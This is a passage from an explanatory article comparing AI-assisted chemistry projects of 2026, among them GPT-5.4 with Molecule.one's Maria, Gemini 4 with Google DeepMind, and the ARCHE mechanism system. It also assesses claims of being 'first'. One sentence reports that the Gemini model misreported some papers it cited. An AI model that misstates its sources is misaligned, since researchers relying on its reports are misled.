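This difference applies to only part of the project. Once the laboratory had a list of ten oxidants, finding the best one again meant testing a fixed set of options. The second campaign was closer still to ordinary optimization, because it mainly varied the amounts of copper and TEMPO. MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous quantities and for problems with more than one goal. A standard optimizer might therefore have done that part as well as GPT-5.4, or better, although the complete grid had the advantage of showing how the yield changed with the dose.

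The two tasks also differ in how easily researchers can measure success. With a lookup table, they can count how many tries each method needs and repeat the test hundreds of times, but an open-ended hypothesis has no such table.

### Later work in 2026

The October 2026 project with Google DeepMind used the same laboratory and is the closest successor to the TEMPO work. According to Syzov, the team asked Gemini 4 Argon and Maria for new ideas roughly as a professor advises a doctoral student. The team suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a one-pot method, in which all the steps happen in one vessel. Within three days, the system had a detailed plan for the nitrogen-removal reaction.

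If that account is right, people let the AI choose the reaction, which they had not done in the TEMPO project. But *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут*, a Russian-language report, says people set the nitrogen-removal task from the start. Syzov's version is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and fits the statement on Molecule.one's homepage that Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived" the process.

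Chemists had to intervene more to fix the experiments than they did in the TEMPO screen. Maria took 30 minutes to plan the first 384 reactions, each with a different pair of starting materials, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robot ran it. The two incompatible ingredients ruined nearly the whole set, but one reaction without the ingredient causing the problem worked. Chemists then ran some reactions of their own and told the system to replace that ingredient. In the next set, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded, and in one of the last runs, six of seven one-pot reactions succeeded.

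Gemini 4 therefore did more than GPT-5.4 to choose the problem, but chemists had to solve a central part of it. They also found that the model had misreported some of the papers it cited. The published record of the TEMPO project doesn't include a failure this large.

The result was also more ambitious as chemistry because it is a new way to build molecules, while TEMPO improved an existing one. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the resulting drug-like structures do not appear in two large compound catalogs. That is useful evidence that the products are unusual, but a molecule can also be missing because nobody thought it worth offering. The companies announced the work on November 30, so other laboratories had had little time to repeat it by early December.

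*Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHE, a system that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities built to explain how reactions happen. Like the TEMPO project, it combines a general language model with a specialized chemistry system. The chemistry system helps to set up quantum-chemical calculations, check the output and find out why a calculation failed.

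The team first tried ARCHE on a reaction that other chemists had already explained. The system received the ingredients and conditions but not the published explanation. Within 24 hours, it found all nine published transition states (the high-energy arrangements that atoms pass through as they react) and three more. It calculated an energy difference of 1.9 kilocalories per mole between the routes to the two mirror-image products, close to the 1.6 implied by experiments.

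The harder test was an unpublished reaction, driven by blue light, that removes iodine from a boron compound. Human collaborators had discovered it and measured a yield of 83%. They had shown that adding TEMPO suppressed it, which suggested that radicals were involved. ARCHE proposed six ways the reaction might start and compared them by calculation. It ruled out one group of these because the energy barriers reached 46 kilocalories per mole, too high at room temperature. It also ruled out direct excitation of the starting material by light, which would need at least 75.8 kilocalories per mole, more than the 63.6 that blue light supplies. It eventually settled on a plausible radical route.

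ARCHE went further than the TEMPO project in explaining a result. GPT-5.4 proposed reasons why TEMPO might help, but neither it nor the chemists have established which is correct. But ARCHE's explanations rest on calculations, and people did the laboratory work on the new reaction. The ARCHE paper calls the process "self-validating", which overstates it, because only a new experiment could confirm the mechanism.

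### What "first" can mean

The table compares the main systems on the four questions. For the Gemini project, it follows Syzov's account.

| System | Problem | What to vary | Experiments | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronin's robot, 2018 | People | People chose the reagents, software chose among mixtures | Robot, with follow-up by a chemist | Four new reactions |
| Coscientist, 2023 | People | Language model | Robot | Known reactions |
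| A-Lab, 2023 | People | Software | Robots | Novelty disputed |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, February 2026 | People | GPT-5 | Automated laboratory | Cheaper recipe, tested on one protein |
| GPT-5.4 and Maria, June 2026 | People chose the reaction, GPT-5.4 the sulfonamides | GPT-5.4 proposed oxidants, others expanded the recipes | Robot and chemists | New use of a known additive, confirmed by the same company |
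| ARCHE, September 2026 | People | ARCHE chose the explanations to test | People in the laboratory, ARCHE by calculation | New explanation, supported by calculation |
| Gemini 4 and Maria, November 2026 | Gemini 4, with guidance | Gemini 4 and Maria, with a major correction by chemists | Robot and chemists | New process, confirmed by the same company |

The claim to be first depends heavily on how much human help "near-autonomous" allows. In the TEMPO project, chemists named the reaction, chose among the proposals and did the final tests by hand. A definition that allows that much human help may also include Cronin's robot, for which people chose the reagents and followed up the predictions. A definition strict enough to exclude the robot might also exclude the TEMPO project.

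A better basis for the claim is the kind of contribution the AI made. Cronin's program learned from the robot's own results and chose among mixtures of reagents that people had supplied. GPT-5.4 used the chemical literature to pick a difficult class of molecules and suggest an ingredient that the latest large study had left out. No system compared here had done this for an organic reaction and had its suggestion confirmed in the laboratory before June 2026.

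Molecule.one can therefore reasonably claim the first published case in which a language model, told which organic reaction to improve, chose the molecules to focus on and proposed a new improvement that experiments then confirmed. Drug companies may have used language models in the same way without reporting it. The work was not the first AI discovery in organic chemistry, or the first time a language model directed a chemistry robot.
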